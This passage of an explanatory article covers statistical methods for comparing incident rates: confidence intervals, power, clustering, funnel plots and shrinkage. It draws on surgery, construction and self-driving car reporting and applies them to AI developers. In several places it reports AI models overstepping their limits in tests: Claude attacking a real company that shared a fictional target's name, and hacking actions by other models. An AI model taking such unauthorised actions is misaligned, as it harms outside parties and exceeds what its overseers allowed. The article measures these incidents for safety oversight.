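The rate for a developer with no incidents also needs an upper limit. If the expected number of incidents is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ, which equals 5% when λ is almost exactly 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which sets the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 3 ÷ *n* after *n* runs without an incident. The same rule shows roughly how many miles a self-driving car must drive to prove that it is safe.

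For a developer with no incidents in 50,000 runs, the upper limit is 6 per 100,000, about the same as the top of Anthropic's interval. (It would be 7.4 with 2.5% in the upper tail, as in the table.) The two records are consistent with equal safety. If both developers had the same true rate and three incidents fell at random among their combined 191,006 runs, all three would occur in Anthropic's runs 40% of the time.

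A hospital with no recorded deaths for an operation may be no safer than others. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes research that compared later death rates at hospitals with such records and at all other hospitals. For repairs of the main artery in the abdomen, the rates were 6.3% at the hospitals with no recorded deaths and 5.8% at the others. For colon cancer surgery, they were 6.0% and 6.6%. For pancreatic cancer surgery, the hospitals with no recorded deaths had a significantly higher death rate, 11.2% against 8.7%. They had also performed fewer operations of every kind studied, which gave them fewer chances to record a death.

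### How many incidents a comparison needs

Statisticians usually compare two rates by taking the logarithm of their ratio, because its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) is easy to calculate. A count with expected value μ has a standard deviation of √μ, which is 1 ÷ √μ as a fraction of the count. A small percentage change in a number changes its natural logarithm by about the same fraction, so the logarithm of the count has a variance of about 1 ÷ μ. The exposure is known and adds no uncertainty. The variances of two independent counts add up, which gives:

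standard error of the log rate ratio = √(1 ÷ μ₁ + 1 ÷ μ₂)

Now let two developers have equal exposure, with the second having twice the true rate of the first. Then μ₂ = 2μ₁, and the standard error is √(1.5 ÷ μ₁). By convention, analysts call a difference statistically significant when the log ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that test, known as 80% *power*, the true log ratio has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

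ln 2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1.5 ÷ μ₁)

μ₁ = 1.5 × (2.80 ÷ 0.693)² = 24.5

An analyst therefore needs about 25 incidents at the safer developer and 49 at the other. Smaller differences require many more.

| True ratio of the rates | Incidents at the safer developer | Incidents at the other |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 2 | 25 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 119 |
| 1.2 | 433 | 519 |

At Anthropic's July rate, a developer would need about 1.15 million runs to expect 25 incidents, roughly eight times as many as that search covered. A regulator who wants to compare chats and coding agents separately needs numbers this large in each group.

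Surgery has the same shortage of events. In 2004 Justin Dimick and colleagues calculated how many operations a hospital would have to perform for anyone to show that its death rate was twice the national average. Levy (2007), in *Say it Ain't So, Joe*, reports that they compared these numbers with hospitals' actual caseloads over three years and found that only heart bypass surgery was common enough. Hip replacement, abdominal artery repair and children's heart surgery were among the operations performed too rarely, so a hospital could have twice the average death rate for one of these without anyone being able to tell the difference from chance. No individual doctor did enough of any one operation.

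*Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) used published results for six kinds of surgery to calculate the chance of detecting poor surgeons in the UK. The 742 surgeons who removed colon cancers did a median of 55 operations each over three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. A surgeon with that caseload and an average death rate would expect one or two deaths, and one with triple the rate would expect five. But only about 20 in 100 surgeons with the tripled rate would fall outside the 95% limit. For 90 in 100 to be detected, each surgeon would need to do more than 200 operations.

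In hip replacement, where 0.4% of patients died, a surgeon with five times the average death rate had less than a 20% chance of being detected. All but one surgeon across the six procedures had officially acceptable results. Harrison and colleagues concluded that an officially acceptable result is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

Low statistical power also makes a flag more likely to be false. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data* cites an analysis in which fewer than 12% of truly poor hospitals were flagged for high mortality, and more than 60% of the hospitals flagged were good.

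### Fifteen years of construction injuries

US employers have used a standard incident rate, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), for about fifty years. It is the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a TRIR of 1 means about 1% of workers have a recordable incident in a year. Companies use TRIR to choose contractors and judge managers.

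In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) tested whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is stable enough to tell a real difference from chance. Ten construction organisations supplied monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each organisation's record and tested how well earlier rates predicted later ones. They found that 96–98% of the variation was random, and that reasonable predictions required at least 100 months of data.

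The report also gives an invented example of two companies. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a TRIR of 1.4, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a TRIR of 0.8. The report treats the records as indistinguishable because their 95% intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap so much. Overlap is not a reliable test, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant, but the formula for the log rate ratio supports the conclusion here. It gives the first company a rate 1.8 times the second's, with an interval of 0.8 to 4.1, which includes 1, the value for equal rates.

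The data appear to contain at least one error. The report gives the total as 3.26 trillion hours, which over 15 years would mean more than 100 million full-time workers across the ten organisations. If the true figure is 3.26 billion, the organisations averaged about 11,000 workers each, which is much more plausible.

Hallowell and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that comparing companies by TRIR is invalid in "nearly every practical circumstance". In their own table, at 50 million hours worked, a company with a TRIR of 1 has a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.13, and a company with a TRIR of 2 has one of 1.83 to 2.18. These intervals don't overlap, so the two companies clearly differ. Monthly rates can be mostly random variation even when long-run rates are far apart.

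The study also found no association between TRIR and deaths. Deaths are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest association, but the result is still a reason to be wary of using minor AI incidents to predict catastrophic ones.

### Several incidents with one cause

The Poisson interval assumes that incidents are independent, but several can share a cause. In four of the six runs behind Anthropic's July incidents, Claude attempted the same exercise and attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target.

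Repeating the exercise added little information about how often such mix-ups occur, because the name clash was present every time. Counting all six runs as independent would therefore make the estimate look more precise than it is. It would give a rate of 4.3 per 100,000 and an interval of 1.6 to 9.3. The upper end of that interval is six times the lower end, compared with 14 times for three incidents.

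When incidents occur in clusters, the variance of their total is roughly the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Here that is 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, compared with 6 for six independent incidents. The ratio of the two, called the *design effect*, is 3. The six runs therefore provide about as much information as two independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.5 to 15 per 100,000.

The three incidents were not fully independent. They and a fourth, which Anthropic found later, all happened in one partner's environments, where a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. If the misunderstanding is the event to count, Anthropic's count is one. Correcting it might prevent most incidents of this kind, so the July rate may be a poor predictor of the rate in future tests.

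Clustering can also create a false difference between companies. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 hacking actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, split 17 to 2. If it had run the models equally often and the actions were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 1,000 times. But the actions came from only a few connected behaviours, so the evidence for a real difference is far weaker than that figure suggests.

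Analysts with access to the transcripts can allow for clustering by resampling whole environments. They draw environments at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the rate, then repeat both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results give a 95% confidence interval for the rate. The method is unreliable when only a few environments had any incidents, as in Anthropic's case.

### Why league tables mislead

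A ranking puts one developer first and another last even if all of them are equally safe. If five identical developers each expect 12 incidents a year, the highest and lowest counts will differ by about eight on average, so a typical table might range from 8 incidents to 16. The developer with 16 would still expect 12 the following year. Because of this effect, called *regression to the mean*, it could report a 25% improvement without having changed anything.

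*League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) shows how to put an interval around a rank. A computer draws a plausible true rate for each institution from that institution's range of uncertainty, ranks the institutions by these rates, and repeats the process thousands of times. If a hospital ranks between 3rd and 14th in 95% of the repetitions, that range is its rank interval.

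They applied the method to 17 heart surgeons in New York State, using death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. The intervals were so wide that only five surgeons clearly belonged in the upper or lower half. The surgeon ranked last had an adjusted death rate of 5.5%, compared with a state average of 3%, but had done only 222 operations and was not significantly worse than average. The two surgeons ranked just above had lower death rates but had done more operations, and both were significantly worse than average.

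More data does not always solve the problem. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared 325 English schools and colleges using exam results for 21,654 students, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. They still could not tell which institution was better in about two thirds of pairs. They recommend using rankings to choose institutions for closer study, not to make final judgments.

### Funnel plots

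A *funnel plot* replaces the ranking with a test of whether each institution differs from a common standard. The horizontal axis shows each institution's size or expected number of events, and the vertical axis can show its ratio of observed to expected events. A line marks a ratio of 1. The limits on either side, usually two and three standard deviations away, are wide for small institutions and narrow for large ones. The University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes how the statistician David Spiegelhalter developed the method in a 2005 paper and how it became standard in England's National Health Service.

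Suppose the reference rate for AI developers is 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. A developer with a million runs would be expected to have 20 incidents, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5. The three-standard-deviation limits are 20 ± 13.4, or about 7 and 33 incidents, which correspond to ratios of observed to expected incidents of 0.33 and 1.67. A developer with 30 incidents would be above the two-standard-deviation limit of 29 but below the three-standard-deviation limit, so its record would justify a closer look but not alarm.

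The normal approximation behind these limits fails for very small developers. A developer with 100,000 runs can expect two incidents and has a 13.5% chance of having none, so even a count of zero could not show that it is unusually safe.

The outer limits are useful when a regulator makes many comparisons. If five equally safe developers are compared in each of eight strata, about two of the 40 comparisons would cross the inner limits by chance. The expected number crossing the outer limits is 0.08.

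Very large developers have the opposite problem. With 100 million runs, the outer limits are 0.93 and 1.07, so a developer 8% above the reference would trigger an alarm. Such a small excess could easily come from differences in how developers label their sessions. When institutions vary by more than chance predicts, statisticians call the data *overdispersed*. Spiegelhalter's solution was to allow for some variation in the underlying rates:

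standard deviation of the ratio = √(1 ÷ expected incidents + τ²)

Here τ is the typical spread that remains after adjustment. The table uses a value of 0.2, or 20%.

| Runs | Expected incidents | Outer limits, chance only | Outer limits with τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 0.10 to 1.90 |
| 10 million | 200 | 0.79 to 1.21 | 0.36 to 1.64 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 0.40 to 1.60 |

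The wider limits prevent alarms over trivial differences, but they also let a large developer have 50% more incidents than expected without triggering an alarm, so the choice of τ matters. Hospital analysts can estimate τ from many institutions, but there are only a few large AI developers, and one dangerous company could raise the estimate enough to widen the limits for all of them, including itself.

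### Pulling estimates towards the average

*Shrinkage* moves each institution's rate towards the overall average, and moves it furthest where the data are weakest. Dimick, Staiger and Birkmeyer (2010), in *Ranking Hospitals on Surgical Mortality*, give the example of a hospital where two of ten patients died after pancreatic surgery, compared with an average death rate of 5%. If the hospital's own rate has a reliability of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best estimate is:

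(0.15 × 20%) + (0.85 × 5%) = 7.25%

They tested the method on US Medicare patients by ranking hospitals on deaths in 2003–2004 and checking what happened in 2005–2006. Hospitals averaged only six pancreatic operations in the first two years. Before shrinkage, the best fifth contained 428 hospitals, of which 403 had no deaths. Shrinkage moved all but 16 of those 403 to the middle groups. In 2005–2006, the new best fifth had a death rate of 2.7%, compared with 7.6% for the original best fifth.

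The benefit of shrinkage depended on the operation. For abdominal artery repair, the best group's later death rate fell only from 4.0% to 3.2% when shrinkage was used to choose the group. For heart bypass, where hospitals averaged 267 operations, shrinkage made no significant difference in finding the best hospitals. It did not help identify the worst hospitals for any of the three operations.

The same calculation works for incident rates. Suppose developers average 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, and the spread in their rates means this average should count as much as 100,000 runs of a developer's own data. Each developer's estimated rate is then (2 + incidents) ÷ (100,000 + runs). Anthropic, with three incidents in 141,006 runs, stays at 2.1 per 100,000, while the developer with none in 50,000 moves from 0 to 1.3.

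Shrinkage moves an institution's estimate toward the overall average when it has little data, which can be too generous. In the research that MDedge describes, hospitals with no recorded deaths from pancreatic surgery later did worse than the rest, so an estimate close to the average would have made them look better than they were. An AI developer that tests little or releases few records would also get a score near the average. Publishing the number of runs beside each estimate would let readers see which scores are based mainly on other companies' data.

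## What self-driving cars' disengagement and crash reports show

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report how often a person had to take over from the software. The state published the counts each year along with each company's mileage, and journalists used them to rank the companies. The reports were a poor guide to which company's cars were safer, even though filing was compulsory and the reports covered one kind of event and one unit of exposure, miles driven. AI developers have never had a comparable record.

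### What counted as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report a disengagement (a switch to human control) when they detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to report the type of road, the cause, and whether the driver or the software started the switch.

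Each company decided for itself whether safety had required a takeover. That is hard to judge, because a driver who grabs the wheel doesn't find out what the car would have done. According to Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's drivers took over many thousands of times a year. The company simulated what would have happened if they hadn't, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe.

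For 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles, a rate over 7,000 times as high. Harris cautions that this doesn't mean Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer, because every company counted disengagements in its own way.

Waymo had a reasonable case for its method, because companies train test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and many of those takeovers are weak evidence about the car. Brad Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, a blog post about the 2018 reports, recommends the same kind of simulated replay. But Waymo built the simulator and chose its assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted, and the public saw only the cases left after this screening.

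Companies could also change how they counted disengagements. Templeton notes that Apple reported every kind of disengagement for the first half of the year, including ordinary software warnings, and then reported only significant ones. Claims Journal later reported that Apple had gone from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. At least part of that improvement probably came from the new way of counting.

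In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 regulations, the California DMV says its old disengagement rule covered any deactivation of self-driving, including routine and precautionary ones. But the text of that rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

The written descriptions did little to resolve this. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation. Drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, some purely out of caution. California gave companies no standard categories of cause, and only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description.

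Khan and colleagues also summarise an earlier study that counted 159,840 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018. The study excluded about 147,000 of them, all from two companies, because their descriptions hardly varied. Any industry average for those years would mainly have reflected how those two companies reported disengagements.

### The 2019 ranking

When the 2019 figures came out, Claims Journal opened its article by reporting that Waymo had driven 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise, backed by General Motors, had driven 12,221. Zoox, a startup, had driven about 1,700.

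The gap between Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates was small enough to be chance. Waymo reported 110 disengagements and Cruise 68. Waymo drove 1.08 times as many miles per disengagement as Cruise, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 1.46, calculated from the log rate ratio. Chance can't explain the gap between either company and Zoox, but the critics had other explanations for gaps like that.

The companies tested on roads of different difficulty. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, with its hills, cable cars and crowded streets. Waymo and Zoox also drove in suburbs and on freeways, where drivers usually need to intervene less. Suppose two companies have identical cars that need help every 8,000 miles in the city and every 40,000 miles in the suburbs. If one company tests only in the city, it will report 8,000 miles per disengagement. If the other splits its miles evenly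 between the two, it will report about 13,300.

The law firm Fenwick (2020) argued that the metric therefore encouraged companies to choose easy roads. It also reported that some in the industry had accused competitors of driving easier miles over time to appear to improve. Fenwick named no company and gave no evidence for the accusation.

The reports also left out testing done outside California. Claims Journal said Arizona and Florida were hubs for testing partly because they did not require disclosure. A company could test unfinished software near its California headquarters and run a mature service in Arizona, and only the unfinished software would appear in the rankings. In 2019, Tesla reported one 12-mile trip in California, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate as high as one disengagement every four miles.

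The reports also left out much of the driving in California itself. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which commercial services require. As a company's cars improved and moved into commercial service, its most successful miles could therefore drop out of the record.

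Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora and had previously led Google's project, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagements could put pressure on the drivers in the cars. A driver might hesitate to take over in order to protect the company's score, which could endanger someone crossing the road. The article gives no example of a driver who delayed for this reason.

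### Critics with something to lose

Most of these critics worked for companies that the figures could embarrass, and at least one of those companies had earlier publicized its own figures. Templeton's post mentions that Waymo's blog announced an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in 2018. A year later, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into its technology and did not distinguish its performance from others'.

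Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous. The regulations required companies to explain the circumstances of each disengagement, so those that complained about a lack of context could have supplied more of it. McPherson thought the companies' explanations were inadequate.

The main defence of the reports was that the public had little other information about self-driving cars. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. In 2018, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog said that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

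The reports showed that companies were testing on public roads, roughly how much they were testing, and what sorts of things were going wrong. A company that needed help every mile was clearly not ready to remove the driver. But the figures could not support a ranking of the leading companies, and the DMV said every year that it had not designed the reports for that purpose.

### What California collects now

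On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that replaced disengagement reports with several other measures. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains which permits each measure covers.

| What companies report | What triggers a report | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a person takes over | Testing and deployment |
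| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles driven | All self-driving miles on public roads | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The same events that the federal regulator requires companies to report | Testing and deployment |

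The new rules fix several of the old problems. Companies must now report miles from commercial services as well as tests. They must report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", according to the California DMV, so they can no longer use a simulator to decide which failures to leave out. The testing rules also require companies to state when they had no crashes, failures or immobilisations, so readers can tell a true zero from a missing report.

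The hard-braking rule depends on the car's measurements, so it leaves little room for judgment. It still doesn't rank developers fairly, because a fleet that drives mainly on 25 mph streets will report few braking events no matter how well it drives.

System failures may be harder to define. The DMV adopted this measure after the industry collectively opposed expanding disengagement reports, and describes a failure as a malfunction or degradation. Khan and colleagues found that faulty prediction, such as misjudging where another road user would go, was the most common cause of disengagements, at 24%. If the software works as designed but predicts wrongly, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, and the rule could then leave out some of the mistakes that matter most.

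### Federal crash reports

Crashes are closer than disengagements to what people care about. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a crash still counts if the system hands control back just before impact.

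NHTSA amended the order in 2025 to give companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The earlier version gave them one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). The most serious crashes are those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or the vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they also include crashes after which a vehicle needs towing.

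Companies report the less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and the amendment narrowed which of these they must report. They must report a crash if they expect property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that, they must report it only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that this filters out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. A company whose stationary cars often get bumped would have reported fewer crashes after June 2025 even if nothing else had changed.

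The amendment also ended the requirement to file a report in months with no crashes, so it is now harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. When NHTSA announced the changes, Consumer Reports said the new version required fewer reports and did not meaningfully address underreporting.

When NHTSA published the first crash figures in 2022, it warned that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another", because companies did not have to report how many vehicles they had or how far those vehicles had travelled. They still don't have to. The Assembly's paper lists 1,352 crashes that companies had reported in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but without mileage nobody can tell whether California's roads are more dangerous for self-driving cars or simply have more of them.

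Companies also differ in how reliably they learn of crashes. A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash immediately from the car's sensors. Most cars with Level 2 systems are driven by private owners, and the manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints.

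In its 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding safety defects. For that purpose, a single report of a car failing to detect a pedestrian can be useful even without mileage data. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports as well. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, although it plans to turn it into a formal regulation. California's new mileage reports could provide some of the missing data, but only for that state.

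### Building a human benchmark

Waymo has tried to get around these problems by comparing its cars with human drivers instead of with its rivals' cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's researchers have described their method for making crash rates comparable in a series of papers. They start by counting only miles with no one at the wheel, since a safety driver could prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

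They then choose outcomes that exist in both sets of records. Waymo has to tell NHTSA about crashes too minor for most people to report to the police, so comparing all of its reported crashes with all police reports would make Waymo look far worse than it should. The researchers instead compare crashes of similar severity, such as those in which someone was injured or an air bag deployed.

The researchers also compare Waymo with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. The figures for human drivers come from police records and estimates of traffic in the areas where Waymo operates. In the earlier studies, they left out freeways because Waymo was not yet carrying passengers on them.

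Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same city is still unfair to Waymo if its cars spend more time in the busy parts. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5. If the fleet's own rate is 1.5, it has 70% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers would have on the same mix of roads, but only 50% fewer than the citywide rate. Waymo's more recent studies weight the human rates this way, which makes the result an observed-to-expected ratio.

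The researchers also have to count in the same unit. If 100 drivers cover 10 million miles between them and have 10 two-car crashes with one another, there is one crash per million miles but two crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the rate for human drivers must also count crashed vehicles, or it would be too low.

Finally, they correct for crashes that are not reported to police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police record 2 injury crashes per million miles, the corrected rate is 2 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9. This is the same correction as dividing a developer's reported rate by its detection rate.

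### Objections to Waymo's comparison

Waymo employees did much of this research, and Waymo has a lot to gain from a good result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, call this a tension between access and independence. Waymo could make the comparison because it knew its own mileage, which the federal crash database doesn't contain. But an operator may also choose which events to count and what to compare them with. Lin and colleagues don't consider such research invalid, but they want operators to be open about their methods and outsiders to repeat the analysis where they can.

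Waymo must report its crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, so it can't quietly leave out the bad ones. The requirement covers crashes it learns about from any source, including lawsuits and news reports. But NHTSA does not require companies to look for more details after an initial report, so the data may miss an injury that someone notices a day later.

In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made a similar comparison using liability claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. IIHS has also prepared a comparison of driverless cars and human drivers, using the federal crash data. It should provide a more independent check, since Waymo took part in the Swiss Re study.

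Another objection is that the human benchmark is too easy to beat. It includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, as well as people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The Swiss Re study addressed part of this objection by also comparing Waymo with people driving recent models, and the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%.

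The average driver is the right benchmark for robotaxis if they replace a typical selection of car journeys. That benchmark may be too easy if they mostly replace trips with professional taxi drivers.

The underreporting correction is also uncertain because nobody can count unreported crashes directly, but we can test how much it matters. An 82% reduction means Waymo's rate is 18% of the benchmark.

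| Change to the human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Remove the correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Assume that careful drivers have half as many crashes | 64% |
| Make both changes | 47% |

The benchmark would have to overstate the human crash rate more than fivefold for the difference to disappear. The correction and the choice of driver could therefore change the size of the advantage a good deal, but they seem very unlikely to explain all of it.

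Chance also has little effect on the comparison of injury crashes. If the human benchmark were 3 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 810 over this distance, compared with 146 for Waymo. The 95% interval for the reduction would be roughly 79% to 85%.

Counting every crash, for both Waymo and human drivers, avoids having to decide who was to blame, though some people would prefer to count only the crashes that Waymo's cars caused. According to the Assembly's paper, 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Fenwick argued that most crashes in early 2020 happened because another vehicle ran into an autonomous car from behind. But a car that brakes hard for no good reason can cause others to hit it. NHTSA investigated Cruise over this in 2023, and Cruise later recalled its software to fix the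 problem.

An injury rate also leaves out harms that don't involve a collision. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights had gone out. Stopped cars can block a street and delay an ambulance.

Even a perfect result for Waymo would not show how it ranks against other companies. A second operator could compare its cars with human drivers in its own cities, but the two percentages would then refer to different roads. The company with the better percentage could still have the less safe cars on every kind of road, as can happen with any pair of observed-to-expected ratios.

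### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher:

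3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take far longer. After n deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √n of the rate, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

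Injuries are much more common, so assessing their rate takes fewer miles. At about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives just under 4 million miles.

Waymo has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's first threshold requires, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths. The Assembly's paper counts two deaths in all the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021. If both occurred during Waymo's 270 million miles, they would compare with about three expected at the human rate. The 95% interval around two deaths runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's death rate could be less than a tenth of the human rate or more than twice as high. The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries is strong, but two deaths would be too few to show whether they reduce deaths.

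Pooling the miles also assumes that the cars stayed much the same. A company that has updated its software many times over hundreds of millions of miles has less evidence about the version it released last week than about its past fleet.

### Checking the claim before the data

The RAVE checklist, published by John Scanlon and colleagues in 2025, is an attempt to turn these lessons into general recommendations for studies that compare self-driving cars' crash records with a benchmark. Its recommendations include matching the crashes counted to the miles counted, and allowing for location, road type and operating conditions. Four of its 15 authors had also worked on Waymo's own safety studies, but others came from outside the company, including two from IIHS. Following the checklist makes a study easier to check but doesn't guarantee that its results are correct.

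Lin and colleagues apply similar ideas to deployed AI systems in general. They describe four ways in which data collected for monitoring can fail to support a comparison:

- *Construct mismatch*: the event is not a good measure of what people want to know. A disengagement, for example, is not the same as a danger.
- *Exposure mismatch*: the count lacks a suitable denominator, as with federal crash totals.
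- *Domain mismatch*: the systems operate in different conditions, such as city streets and freeways.
- *Capture and governance mismatch*: the companies record events differently, or control the evidence used to judge them.

The proposed solution is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a comparison claims and assumes. Evaluators would start with the claim and then decide what data it needs, instead of starting with the data available.

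One example is the claim that Developer A's coding agent is less likely than Developer B's to delete customers' files without permission. A contract would define an unauthorised deletion, including whether attempts that a safeguard blocked count. The denominator would be tasks in which the agent could delete files. The contract would also specify which kinds of customers and permissions the claim covers, how each developer finds deletions, who can inspect the logs, and who chose the comparison.

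Such a contract would have prevented many of the misleading rankings of self-driving cars, because no one could have filled it in honestly. But Lin and colleagues only argue for the contract. They have not tested whether evaluators who use one reach more accurate conclusions, and they say more research is needed on how well it would work outside driving.

### What carries over to chatbots and agents

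AI regulators could copy several of California's new rules fairly directly. They could define some incidents by measurements, as California does for hard braking. For an AI agent, one such incident might be any attempt to contact a server outside an approved list. Regulators could also require developers to report exposure along with incidents, to cover both testing and commercial use, and to confirm when they found no incidents.

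NHTSA's warning about uneven data also applies to AI developers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can search the logs, much as a robotaxi operator can check its cars' sensor data. A developer that lets people download a model and run it themselves may learn of an incident only if a user reports it, much like a manufacturer of privately owned cars.

The mile is harder to replace, because developers would have to agree on a separate denominator for each kind of incident. The lack of a human benchmark is a bigger problem. Waymo can compare itself with people because millions of them drive on the same streets, and the police and insurers record many of their crashes. Nobody keeps similar records of how often programmers delete the wrong database or how often friends give dangerous advice. A few professions have more comparable data. For example, a hospital could compare the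 errors its doctors make with and without AI, if the patients are similar. But several hundred agents working together over a weekend have no obvious human equivalent, so for tasks like that, developers can only be compared with one another or with a fixed standard.

AI developers do have the advantage of accumulating exposure much faster than self-driving companies, which had to wait years for enough miles. To show that a certain harm occurs in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, a developer would need 30 million conversations without an incident. ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, probably has that many in less than a day. But the developer may still not know whether any of those conversations ended in harm, whereas a serious crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness.

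## What happened when surgeons' death rates were published

New York State's reports on heart surgery avoided most of the faults of California's disengagement reports. A death is much easier to define than a disengagement. The state also collected enough detail to adjust for how sick each surgeon's patients were, and it audited hospitals' data. Recorded death rates then fell sharply. But researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the reports caused, and about how often surgeons protected their scores by turning away very sick patients.

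### How the reports worked

The state's Department of Health set up the system in 1989, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. It covers coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. For every operation, the hospital reports who operated, whether the patient survived, and roughly 40 facts about the patient's condition before surgery, such as age and kidney failure.

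The department uses these facts in a logistic regression to estimate each provider's expected deaths. It then multiplies the observed-to-expected ratio by the statewide death rate, which gives a *risk-adjusted mortality rate*. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) shows how this works. In 2015, Lenox Hill Hospital in Manhattan had 8 deaths in 259 bypass operations, or 3.09%. The model expected 1.84%, and the statewide rate was 1.56%:

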